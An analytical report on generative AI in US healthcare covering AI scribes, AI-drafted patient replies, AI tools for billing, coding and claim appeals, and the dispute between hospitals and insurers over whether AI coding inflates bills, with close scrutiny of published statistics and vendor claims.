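The Permanente Medical Group analyzed its own rollout of an AI scribe and estimated that it saved 15,791 hours, a much-quoted total reported in the AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* (2025). Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 physicians used the scribe in 2,576,627 patient encounters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes save 16K documentation hours at Permanente Medical Group*.

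The 15,791 hours saved average 22 seconds per encounter, or 2 hours and 10 minutes per physician over a period of up to 15 months. The average physician used the scribe about 355 times, or between five and six times a week. The title of the AMA's article on the rollout refers to saving an hour a day, which would take more than 160 visits a day at 22 seconds each. The AMA also converts the total into 1,794 eight-hour days, but 15,791 divided by eight is 1,974.

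The time saved varied widely among physicians. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that high users saved two and a half times more per note than less frequent users. Physicians in mental health, emergency medicine and primary care were most likely to use the scribe, and those in urology, obstetrics and infectious disease were least likely. Because physicians chose how much to use it, the total is weaker evidence of its effect than the results of either large trial, but the 22 seconds per visit is close to UCLA's 23.

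Headline percentages also need careful reading. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) also reports that the Philadelphia-based system reduced "pajama time", meaning after-hours work on records, by up to 16.6%. Because both figures are given as "up to", they describe the best result rather than the typical one. Chart closure time also measures how soon a clinician finishes the record, so it can improve a great deal with little change in the minutes worked.

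### Drafting replies to patients

Patients' messages to their clinicians rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year between 2020 and 2025, an increase of 153%, according to a study of about 8 billion encounters in Epic's records described in AJMC (2026). Office visits rose by 17% over the same period and telephone encounters fell by 6%, so the messages mostly added to clinicians' other work. The number of Americans with an active Epic record also grew, from 94 million to 140 million, according to NYU Langone's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare*. These figures imply that total messages nearly quadrupled. Clinicians receive no separate payment for answering most of these messages.

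When a patient's message arrives, the drafting tool sends its text to a language model, usually with details from the chart such as current medicines and recent results. Instructions from the hospital or vendor set the tone and length. The draft appears in the clinician's inbox, where the clinician can edit it or start over. Working from text avoids speech recognition errors, but the model can still omit or invent things. It also has to detect when there is too little information for an answer. If a woman with a broken hip asks about her painkillers, for example, a nurse might first want to know whether the pain is new or getting worse.

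Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patients. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians used the available draft about 20% of the time, and response times improved by 7%. Reading and rejecting a draft also takes time, which reduces any benefit from the drafts they do use.

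### The Dartmouth test

Researchers at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing such drafts would need. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) classes three of the six models they tested as commercial: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS. The others were small versions of Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3 that a hospital can run on its own computers. Garewal and Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), both refer to "six commercial models". The announcement also names ChatGPT, but the model tested was GPT-OSS, which is also downloadable and is not the model behind ChatGPT.

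The announcement cites 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but the researchers used 144,000 of them to train models. They used 700 messages for testing. To protect patients' privacy, they tested the three commercial models on only 100 of these, which they had partly synthesised from real messages.

For each message the researchers compared a model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. A separate AI model took the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The final score, F1, combines them:

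F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemini scored highest, with a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average F1 of 0.26, after the researchers gave it a list of themes that clinicians' replies tend to cover. By this measure, a clinician would delete four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret Gemini's F1 as a 26% reduction in editing. Claude's best F1 was 0.25, while GPT-OSS scored 0.09.

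A draft can score low without being medically wrong, because two competent clinicians may give different advice, or the same advice in different detail. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. The scores don't separate mistakes from differences in judgement, so Garewal's statement that drafts "frequently introduced errors" goes further than the scores can support.

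The evidence on follow-up questions is clearer. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the three small models, without special instructions, did so in only 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

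All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. There seems to be no published rerun of the test with newer models. They may well ask better questions, since simply listing the themes raised the small models' rate of symptom questions from 2% to 26%. The overall score could be harder to improve, because even a capable model cannot match a particular clinician's reply without knowing that clinician's habits. Training on real replies and on examples built around the themes brought one small model's score to 0.25, almost level with Gemini's.

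Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, says that heavily editing a draft can take longer than writing from scratch. This is his judgement from practice, as the study did not time anyone editing drafts. Burdick also says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

### Whether modest savings justify the cost

Garewal argues that hospitals keep buying scribes because small time savings per visit add up across a large system. But when a hospital pays for each clinician's access, ten times as many clinicians would save ten times as many hours at roughly ten times the price, so a large total of hours saved is weak evidence that the purchase is worthwhile.

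AI scribes bring in little extra income. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate it at $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, and some of that may come from higher billing codes rather than more visits. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) puts the price of commercial scribes at $99 and up, presumably per clinician per month. A scribe at the low end could therefore pay for itself, but one that costs $200 a month would not on this income alone. Neither figure includes the cost of training staff.

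The financial case is stronger where a hospital already pays people to take notes. Wisconsin cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and reported that its costs fell by $4.4 million. But human scribes may save clinicians more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments that reduced documentation time by 36%.

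Reducing burnout is probably the best reason to buy an AI scribe. In the Wisconsin trial, burnout fell significantly, and 35.4% of clinicians had high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56.1% without it. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did not improve significantly. Burnout and workload scores also improved at UCLA, but these were secondary outcomes and some of the differences could be due to chance. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days among 263 clinicians in six health systems, but it compared the same people before and after, without a control group.

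All these results depend on reports from clinicians who knew whether they had a scribe. Some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or relief that their employer had done something about paperwork. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* finds that the effect on burnout varies enough between settings that a hospital new to the technology might see none.

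Still, a scribe could make work less tiring without saving much time, because the clinician can look at the patient instead of typing. In interviews with ten Wisconsin participants, clinicians described less stress and more attention to patients, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. Garewal reports that 84% of physicians at Permanente saw a positive effect on communication with patients and 82% were more satisfied with their work.

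However, clinicians have to check the drafts, and the notes may be longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that found a modest time saving but also longer notes, which take other clinicians more time to read. At Providence, a health system based in Washington state, after-hours documentation did not fall immediately. According to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI*, the researchers' explanation was that clinicians at first checked drafts in the evening, and did this less as they got used to the tool.

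On this evidence, a scribe is a reasonable purchase for clinicians who want one and will use it at most visits, particularly in primary care. Buying one for everyone is harder to justify, because about two-thirds of the clinicians with access in the five-centre study had no record of using it for even half of their visits. The case for reply drafts is weaker. Burdick guesses that clinicians would have to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially, and by the Dartmouth measure they would still have to do about three-quarters of the editing with even the best model.

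## Generative AI in billing and collection

A hospital can measure the return on a billing tool more easily than on a scribe, because the hospital either collects the money for a claim or loses it. Garewal calls revenue cycle management (RCM) the "clearest commercial case" for generative AI. Many finance leaders are interested, but only about two in five of their organisations seem to use it for billing. Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell the technology.

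### What the tools do at each step

Hospitals automated parts of billing long before generative AI. AHA's *3 Ways AI Can Improve Revenue-Cycle Management* (2024) gives the example of Auburn Community Hospital, a 99-bed hospital in New York State. Nearly a decade earlier, Auburn began using software that repeats routine clerical tasks, picks out terms in text and learns from past cases. The hospital has since halved the number of discharged patients without a final bill.

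Most older billing software applies fixed rules to structured data, so it can flag an empty field or conflicting codes. It makes little use of free text such as a surgeon's notes or an insurer's letter. Generative tools can work with this text, so they help most where staff would otherwise spend hours reading.

| Step | Older software | What a generative tool reads | What it produces | Who approves |
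|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage check | Sends the insurer a standard electronic query | The insurer's reply and plan documents | A summary of coverage and likely patient costs | Registration clerk |
| Prior authorisation | Checks whether a procedure is on the insurer's list | The chart and the insurer's medical policy | A completed request with a justification | Clinician or nurse, then the insurer |
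| Charge capture | Turns orders into charges and flags expected items that are missing | Operation and nursing notes | A list of services that staff provided but did not charge for | Billing or charge-review staff |
| Clinical documentation improvement (CDI) | Flags charts by keyword or laboratory value | The whole chart | A draft question to the physician | CDI specialist, then the physician |
| Coding | Matches terms in the notes to codes | Notes, reports and the discharge summary | Suggested codes with supporting passages | Coder, or nobody if coding is fully automatic |
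| Claim check | Tests the claim against format and coding rules | The claim, the chart and the payer's policy | A warning and a proposed correction | Biller or coder |
| Denial | Sorts claims by the payer's reason code | The denial letter, claim and contract | The likely cause and a next step | Denials specialist |
| Appeal | Fills in a standard letter | The denial, chart and policy | A letter that cites the evidence | Nurse, coder or physician |
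| Patient billing | Sends statements and reminders on a schedule | The bill, the insurer's explanation and the hospital's aid policy | Answers to questions and payment options | Billing staff, or nobody if a chatbot replies directly |

Generative AI adds least to the coverage check, since a standard query usually returns a standard answer. Its value in charge capture depends on how the insurer pays. If a surgeon's note mentions an implant that nobody charged for, adding the charge could raise the payment from an insurer that pays a percentage of charges. It would rarely change what Medicare pays for an inpatient stay, because that payment is based on the diagnosis-related group (DRG).

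### Asking the insurer's permission

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval before treatment. Many private plans require it for a planned hip replacement, but the woman with the broken hip had emergency surgery and could not wait for approval.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) draws on a closed workshop with executives from hospitals, insurers and technology companies. It reports that four large insurers between them require authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but only 3% of those codes need it at all four. Each round of a request costs the provider $20–$30 and the insurer $40–$50. A generative tool can compare the patient's chart with the insurer's policy, complete the form and write the justification.

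Prior authorization letters written by generative AI tend to argue the medical case well and get administrative details wrong. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters requesting kidney-disease drugs. They rated the clinical reasoning as strong in 26 letters, but only 23 had correct diagnosis codes. In several, the model chose a more advanced stage of kidney disease than the test results supported. One letter cited an irrelevant trial of an anaemia drug. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) likewise found strong clinical content and weak "administrative scaffolding".

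Insurers use the codes to decide coverage, so a persuasive letter can fail because of one wrong digit. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but real charts are messier than the short, standardised cases in the kidney study. Aiumtrakul and colleagues did not send the letters to insurers, so the study has no approval rate.

### CDI prompts to physicians

AKASA, which sells billing AI to hospitals, says CDI is harder than coding because the reviewer needs laboratory results, imaging, vital signs and medicines as well as the notes. Garewal reports that 43% of the 120 health systems in the Eliciting Insights survey used AI for CDI.

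Older software might flag the hip patient's chart because her haemoglobin fell below a set value, but the CDI specialist would then have to read the chart and write the query. A generative tool drafts the query with the evidence attached, and the specialist checks it and sends it to the surgeon.

A question worded as "Please document acute blood loss anaemia" gives the surgeon the answer. Under professional guidance, clinical documentation integrity (CDI) staff should present the clinical facts, offer reasonable alternatives and leave out any effect on payment. A generative tool that writes these questions needs the same limits, particularly if its vendor advertises the revenue it brings in.

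When AI prompts the surgeon while the note is still a draft, it avoids an email a week later, but no specialist checks the question first. The only review may be a click by a physician trying to finish the note.

Fortune (2026) reported an audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise in a code for anaemia after blood loss among new mothers. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. The case comes from an insurers' analysis and does not establish that AI suggested the diagnoses, but the hospital system's checks did not keep the unsupported codes out of its claims.

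### Suggested codes and automatic coding

Cleveland Clinic (2025) says its staff typically review more than 100 documents per case and choose from over 140,000 codes, which can take up to an hour. Its coding assistant, from AKASA, can process more than 100 documents in a minute and a half, according to HIT Consultant. Coders still have to check the suggestions, so the time saved is much less than the difference between those figures. Oliver Wyman's *AI in revenue cycle is delivering results across healthcare* cites reductions in coding time of "up to nearly 46%" for complex cases, but this is the best result, not a typical one.

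Older coding software matches terms and can code "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia unless it has a rule for negatives. A language model uses the surrounding text and can show the passage behind each suggested code.

In fully automatic coding, the tool gives each case a confidence score. Cases that score above the hospital's threshold go straight to billing, and a coder reviews the rest. This works best for short, repetitive records such as routine X-ray reports. For a long hospital stay, a high score can be misleading if the tool has missed a document or a note is wrong.

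Coding tools can be less accurate on complex cases. *CODEXA*, a tool from a public health network in South Australia, had an F1 score of 71% across all hospital cases, according to *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*. Its score was 58% on complex acute stays, excluding routine kidney dialysis, which is easy to code. About a third of the codes it suggested for those stays were wrong, and it missed more than 40% of the correct ones. The tool is not generative and uses Australian codes, so its scores do not carry over to American products. But a US vendor could also report high overall accuracy if most of its test cases were simple.

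Human coding is also an imperfect standard. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* cites studies in which error rates ranged from 3% to 30% and coders agreed as little as 60–80% of the time on complex cases. An automated tool could make fewer errors than human coders and still do more damage, because it may repeat the same error on thousands of claims before anyone notices.

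### One denied claim, from reason code to appeal

Before a hospital submits a claim, software checks it for errors that would lead to a denial. Generative tools can also check whether the chart supports the codes. Abridge, which makes the scribe used in the Wisconsin trial, has launched a tool for this (Cass, 2026, *Abridge expands into mid-revenue cycle*). If a hospital buys both products, the same vendor's software would draft the note and then check whether it supports the bill.

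Insurers still refuse to pay, or underpay, some claims that pass these checks. Suppose the woman with the broken hip has Medicare Advantage, a private plan that replaces traditional Medicare. The hospital's claim includes acute blood loss anaemia, which puts her stay in a DRG worth $16,000, but the plan pays $12,500, the amount for the stay without the anaemia. (These amounts and the clinical details below are invented.)

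The payment notice carries reason code 150, from a standard list that US payers use. It means the payer thinks the information submitted does not support the level of service billed. Code 197 would have meant that prior authorisation was missing, and code 50 that the payer considered the care medically unnecessary. Older software can use the number to put the claim in the right queue, but the number does not identify the disputed diagnosis. In its letter, the plan explains that its reviewer rejected the diagnosis of anaemia because the patient had no transfusion. The generative tool extracts this reason and the appeal deadline from the letter.

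The tool then searches the chart, which shows that her haemoglobin fell from 12.6 grams per decilitre before surgery to 8.3 the next morning. The surgeon ordered repeat tests, prescribed iron and confirmed the diagnosis in answer to the CDI query. The tool also retrieves the plan's criteria, as in the "policy-grounded" approach of *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026).

A denials specialist, often a nurse, decides whether to appeal. If the surgeon called a patient's fall in haemoglobin expected and unimportant, the hospital should accept the lower payment, even if an AI tool could write a convincing appeal letter.

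The evidence here supports an appeal. The draft identifies the claim and the disputed diagnosis, then gives the haemoglobin results with their dates and places in the record. It must also address the plan's point about transfusion. Keisha Downes, a revenue executive at Beth Israel Lahey Health whom Gale quotes, explains that coding guidelines allow a diagnosis that required evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay or more nursing care. Transfusion is only one possible treatment, so the letter cites the repeat tests and the iron, and requests the remaining $3,500.

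The specialist compares each value with the chart, opens each reference and deletes anything the record does not support. A physician may also review the clinical argument. Staff then upload the letter and records to the plan's portal before the deadline and keep the confirmation. If the plan upholds its decision, the hospital may be able to appeal to a higher level.

Drafting tools could make it worthwhile for hospitals to contest denials they now don't appeal. PHTI reports that providers and patients appeal only 12% of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials, and that 82% of those appeals succeed. Appeals of the other 88% of denials would probably succeed less often, because people tend to appeal their strongest cases.

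A better appeal letter will not always help, because some reviewers give letters minimal consideration (*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, 2025). There seems to be no published comparison of success rates for AI-drafted and staff-written appeals.

After the insurer pays, the hospital bills the patient for the rest. Generative AI tools can explain the bill, suggest a payment plan or check whether the patient may qualify for financial help. A mistake can cost the patient money. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells someone they earn too much for charity care, they may never apply.

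### What the HFMA surveys measured

The Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a professional body for hospital finance staff, has worked with several companies on surveys of AI in billing. The best-known result comes from AKASA's *Health Systems See Promise in Generative AI for Documentation* (2025). AKASA commissioned the survey, which reached 519 chief financial officers and revenue cycle leaders in April 2025, 80% of whom said their organisations were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI for the revenue cycle.

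The later figure of 37% comes from PayZen's *State of Healthcare Affordability* (2026), a survey of 205 revenue cycle leaders. PayZen, which sells an AI platform for patient payments, conducted the survey with HFMA. The survey measured current use, which was 48% among systems with at least $5 billion in revenue and 24% among those with less than $1 billion.

The two results are consistent because about half of the 80% were only exploring. Fierce Healthcare's *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges* reports that about 40% were piloting or implementing and 39% were exploring. The 40% is close to PayZen's 37%, although the samples differ and some respondents may not have counted their pilots as use.

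Garewal describes the 80% as a "38-point jump" in under two years, and Oliver Wyman makes the same mistake. The earlier figure was 58%, so the rise was 22 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms. The comparison is also loose because the 80% covers exploring, piloting or implementing the technology, while respondents in 2023 said they were "actively considering" it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital leaders honing in on revenue cycle for generative AI*.

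The finding that 45% apply AI to denials also needs correcting. PayZen's press release *Healthcare Financial Pressures Mount* (2026) presents it as a share of all health systems, but the full report's table presents it as a share of those that use AI. Only 37% of systems use AI, so the share of all systems is about 17%. Probably few systems answered the question, too. All the percentages in the table would fit ten small systems, ten medium-sized ones and 20 large ones, in which case the 45% represents 18 respondents.

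About 17% of small health systems and 14% of large ones use AI for denials. The difference looks much larger in published figures that count only systems already using AI. Among those systems, Digital Health Insights' *AI’s benefits have reached the revenue cycle, but adoption remains uneven* (2026) reports that 70% of smaller ones use AI for denials, and PayZen gives 30% for the largest. Multiplying these figures by each group's rate of AI use gives the estimates for all systems.

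Two other HFMA surveys asked about AI more broadly. HFMA and the consultancy Guidehouse surveyed 191 executives in late 2025 for Guidehouse's *2026 Revenue Cycle Management Trends* (2026). Fifty-nine per cent had implemented no AI or automation in the revenue cycle, 39% had tools for particular tasks, and 2% had integrated them fully or mostly. Guidehouse runs billing operations for hospitals, so it too has a commercial interest. HFMA also reports that about half of the 272 members in another survey, analysed by the coding-software company Solventum, had implemented AI in coding, denials or documentation work.

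| Company, and where reported | When | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKASA, in Becker's Hospital Review | 2023 | More than 250 | "Actively considering" generative AI in the revenue cycle | 58% |
| AKASA | April 2025 | 519 | Exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI | 80% |
| Solventum, in HFMA | May–June 2025 | 272 | AI in coding, denials or documentation work | About half |
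| Guidehouse | Late 2025 | 191 | Any AI or automation in the revenue cycle | 41% |
| PayZen | 2026 | 205 | Using generative AI in the revenue cycle | 37% |

HFMA contrasts the Solventum result with a survey by Experian Health, another billing-software company, in which 14% said they were using AI. The federal researchers found that 45% of hospitals used AI to suggest billing codes in 2025. Finance leaders may not count code suggestions inside the electronic health record (EHR) as a revenue cycle tool. About two in five is a fair estimate of use in 2025 and early 2026, but it includes pilots and single-purpose tools.

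### What hospitals report and what vendors claim

Cleveland Clinic has the best-documented deployment. It introduced AKASA's coding assistant at all its US locations over four months in 2025, then began rolling out the company's clinical documentation integrity (CDI) tool. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the CDI tool found possible missed diagnoses in about 15% of the inpatient cases it reviewed, and that coders accepted half of its recommendations.

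If each case had about one recommendation, coders added codes to roughly 7% or 8% of cases. They rejected as many suggestions as they accepted. Some of the rejected codes may have been defensible, but a system that automatically billed every suggestion would have added many codes that trained staff did not think belonged on the claims.

AKASA's *Cleveland Clinic leads in GenAI accuracy* advertises $3 million in net new revenue per 10,000 discharges ($300 per discharge) and $9,000 per "confirmed opportunity", which it attributes to "leading health systems" rather than to Cleveland Clinic alone. Together, these figures imply about 333 confirmed opportunities per 10,000 discharges, or 3%. This could be consistent with Cleveland Clinic's acceptance rate, since many added codes do not change the payment. But the figures are a vendor's estimates of its own product's value, and a hospital would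 need a comparison group to know how much its coders would have found anyway.

Methodist Health System in Omaha and its vendor, AKASA, give different estimates of how much staff time AKASA's software saves. The software checks the status of claims that insurers have not yet paid. Fierce Healthcare cites a case study in which it did the work of nearly 14 full-time employees, resolving 56,118 accounts in eight months and saving 5,559 hours. Methodist's chief financial officer, Jeff Francis, estimates that it freed the time of eight employees. At 40 hours a week, 5,559 hours over eight months is the work of only four employees. The figures may cover different periods or tasks, but the hospital's own estimate is safer than the vendor's. Methodist has used AKASA since 2019, so much of the gain may come from older automation rather than generative AI.

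Francis also says that Methodist now reviews coding before it sends the bill. Previously, it sent denied or underpaid claims to an outside company months later. He reports more accurate claims and faster payment but gives no figures.

For prior authorisation, PHTI cites a Cleveland Clinic pilot with Optum Rx, a drug benefit manager owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The pilot cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%, according to Optum's own figures. The approach is promising because the insurer's side specifies what it needs before the clinician submits the request.

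HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit hospital company, expects AI to save it about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. The forecast includes savings from automating revenue management, but also covers work outside billing.

Hospitals rarely put their names to accounts of failed billing projects, so the published results are probably better than typical ones. In the AKASA survey, finance leaders most often cited integration with existing systems, cost and data security as barriers. HealthLeaders reports that many revenue cycle leaders distrust the tools' accuracy and worry about invented content. HFMA reports that the share of Experian's respondents using AI or automation for claims fell from 62% in 2022 to 31% in 2024. A change in respondents or in what they understood by AI is a more likely explanation than hospitals abandoning half their software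 in two years, but the figures still do not suggest steady progress.

### Why finance departments were willing to buy

Hospitals already record their denial rates, the days they take to send a bill and the payment for each claim, so they can compare these figures before and after installing a billing tool. The benefit of reducing physicians' fatigue is hard to express in dollars. Digital Health Insights cites Oliver Wyman's finding that organisations favour AI uses that fit existing workflows and have measurable effects. Many hospitals also pay outside companies for coding or appeals, so they can compare the software's price with what they already spend.

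Finance leaders who responded to the AKASA survey estimated that incomplete or inaccurate documentation put 8.49% of their revenue at risk, or about $85 million a year for a system with $1 billion in revenue. This figure is the executives' guess, collected for a company that sells the remedy, and revenue at risk is not necessarily lost. Still, it helps explain why nearly 60% of them saw finding missed reimbursement as a main use for generative AI.

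Billing errors also seem less dangerous than clinical ones. A wrong code does not change the dose of a drug, and a coder or the insurer may catch it before anyone pays. A hospital can therefore try a billing tool without first persuading its physicians that it is safe for patients.

That reasoning holds for a mistyped claim but is weaker for other steps. A flawed prior authorisation request can delay treatment. A false diagnosis can stay in the chart and mislead the next physician, and a more expensive code can increase the patient's share of the bill. A hospital that bills for conditions its patients did not have also risks prosecution for fraud.

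### Automated claims and automated refusals

Insurers use AI on the same transactions. Before treatment, their tools sort authorisation requests by complexity and help staff decide them. After treatment, the tools look for claims that seem too expensive for the diagnosis or that differ from those of similar providers. Some insurers then reduce the payment automatically, a practice called downcoding, and the provider has to appeal to recover the difference.

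The American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal. PHTI, which has less at stake, also describes algorithms that adjust unusually high visit codes. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after providers opposed them and state regulators scrutinized them. PHTI warns that broad cuts may hurt small, rural and independent hospitals most, because they are less likely to have the AI tools that raised other hospitals' billing.

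Insurers say they are responding to what hospitals started. Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, complained that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", according to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*. A Blue Cross study estimated that AI-assisted coding added $942 million in costs through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). Hospitals dispute that their tools inflate bills and say they need AI to contest insurers' refusals.

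Denials seem to be rising. In Experian's surveys, the share of providers with at least 10% of claims denied rose from 30% in 2022 to 38% in 2024, and AJMC (2025) reports 41% for the latest survey. Guidehouse found that 20% of providers had final denial rates above 5%, up from 12% a year earlier, and that 73% saw more denials or underpayments with unclear reasons. None of these surveys measures how much of the increase comes from insurers' AI. Providers also blame missing data and staff shortages, and some of the rise came before generative tools were common.

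When providers and insurers both automate, each letter can cost less to produce, but the number of letters can grow. By PHTI's estimates, one round of prior authorisation costs the two sides a combined $60–$80. If AI halved that cost but the average request took three rounds, the total would rise to $90–$120. Workshop participants called such exchanges "bot wars", and one provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". PHTI found no evidence that AI had yet lowered the average cost per claim after including the price of the software.

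Better data exchange would settle some disputes. A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and certain other plans to offer an electronic connection for prior authorisation by 1 January 2027. Hospitals will be able to use it to look up requirements, submit requests and receive decisions. This should reduce denials for missing documents, but the rule doesn't stop insurers from setting their own tests of medical necessity. Hospitals and insurers will still disagree about hard cases, and both will have software to draft their arguments at low cost.

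Patients are starting to use such software too. PYMNTS reports that they have historically appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and lost more than half of those appeals. The nonprofit Counterforce Health and the start-up Sheer Health now offer tools that compare a denial letter with the patient's policy and draft an appeal. A patient who uses one has no coder or nurse to check the draft, and may not notice if the tool has misread the policy.

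## Whether AI coding tools record illness better or inflate bills

Insurers say hospitals' AI tools are inflating bills. Hospitals and toolmakers say the tools record illnesses that busy clinicians used to leave out. Both could be right, since the same tool may add real diagnoses to some charts and unsupported ones to others. Most of the evidence comes from insurance claims, which show what a hospital billed but not whether the patient had the condition.

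### What one diagnosis adds to the payment for a delivery

The insurers' main example is childbirth. A mother who bleeds heavily can develop acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, which has the same diagnosis code as the hip patient's acute blood loss anaemia. Medicare's system has three diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) for an ordinary vaginal delivery: 807 for mothers with no secondary diagnosis that affects payment, 806 for those with a "complication or comorbidity" (CC), and 805 for those with a major one. The anaemia counts as a CC, according to RACmonitor, so it can move a delivery from DRG 807 to DRG 806.

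Before adjustments for local wages and other factors, the payment is:

payment = base rate × weight of the DRG

Suppose the base rate is $7,000 and the weights are 0.60 for DRG 807 and 0.70 for DRG 806. The hospital would receive $4,200 for the delivery without anaemia and $4,900 with it, a difference of $700, or about 17%. These are round numbers for illustration; CMS publishes the exact weights each year.

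Few new mothers have Medicare, but many private insurers use the same groups and negotiate their own base rates. At a private base rate of $14,000, recording the anaemia would add $1,400 to the payment. If a hospital with 2,000 such deliveries a year began recording it in 12.3% of them instead of 4.0%, it would collect about $232,000 more a year, assuming none of the additional patients had another CC.

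That assumption matters because a second CC does not raise the payment once the first has moved the patient into DRG 806. Many diagnoses never affect payment. RACmonitor reports that about 21% of diagnosis codes are CCs and almost 5% are major CCs. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) is therefore wrong to write in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* that each secondary diagnosis allows a hospital to bill more.

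As with the hip patient, the extra code raises coding intensity whether or not the mother was anaemic, but it is upcoding only if she was not. Upcoding can be an honest mistake, and it is fraud only if the hospital knew the claim was false or ignored signs that it was.

A diagnosis can also be correct but unimportant. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but that some "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Medicare sets its weights from the average cost of past patients in each group. If hospitals used to record anaemia mainly in serious cases and now record mild ones too, an accurate code can bring in more money than the hospital spent on the extra care. Medicare recalculates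 the weights every year, but it uses older claims, so the correction comes late.

### The March 2026 study

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members. They work with Blue Health Intelligence, BCBSA's data partner. They counted an admission as complex if its DRG included a CC or major CC, and left out DRGs that have only one level.

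The share of complex admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its growth, but a rise of 13 percentage points in three years is large.

The maternity analysis grouped hospitals differently, by growth in the anaemia code. At hospitals where the code's share of maternity admissions grew by more than 30%, that share rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share of admissions with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the remaining hospitals, the code's share rose from 7.9% to 8.2% and the transfusion share stayed at 1.1%. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) calls both sets of fast-growing hospitals "high-growth", but they are not the same hospitals. A chart in BCBSA's web article shows a steeper rise in the anaemia code, from 3% to 15%,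 without explaining the difference.

Inpatient cost per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of this, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without a matching increase in care. They calculated what the later admissions would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. This method removes the effect of higher prices but attributes the whole change in complexity to coding, so the estimate is too high if some patients really were sicker. The researchers also compared diagnoses with treatment only for anaemia, so they have little basis for saying that care did not increase for other admissions.

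They estimate that the anaemia code added $22 million in spending over the study period. BCBSA's web article gives $22 million as the cost "in one year", which is probably an error.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) published much larger national estimates of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. Neither figure appears in the study, which covers no outpatient claims, so readers cannot check how BCBSA arrived at the outpatient estimate, almost three-quarters of its $2.3 billion total. BCBSA wrote in its press release that the spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding, but HFMA reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" it.

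### The September 2026 analysis

In a second analysis, published on 24 September 2026, BCBSA estimated that more complex coding cost its member companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, or about 70%. BCBSA argues that many such diagnoses are easy for AI to find because they can come from a single laboratory value.

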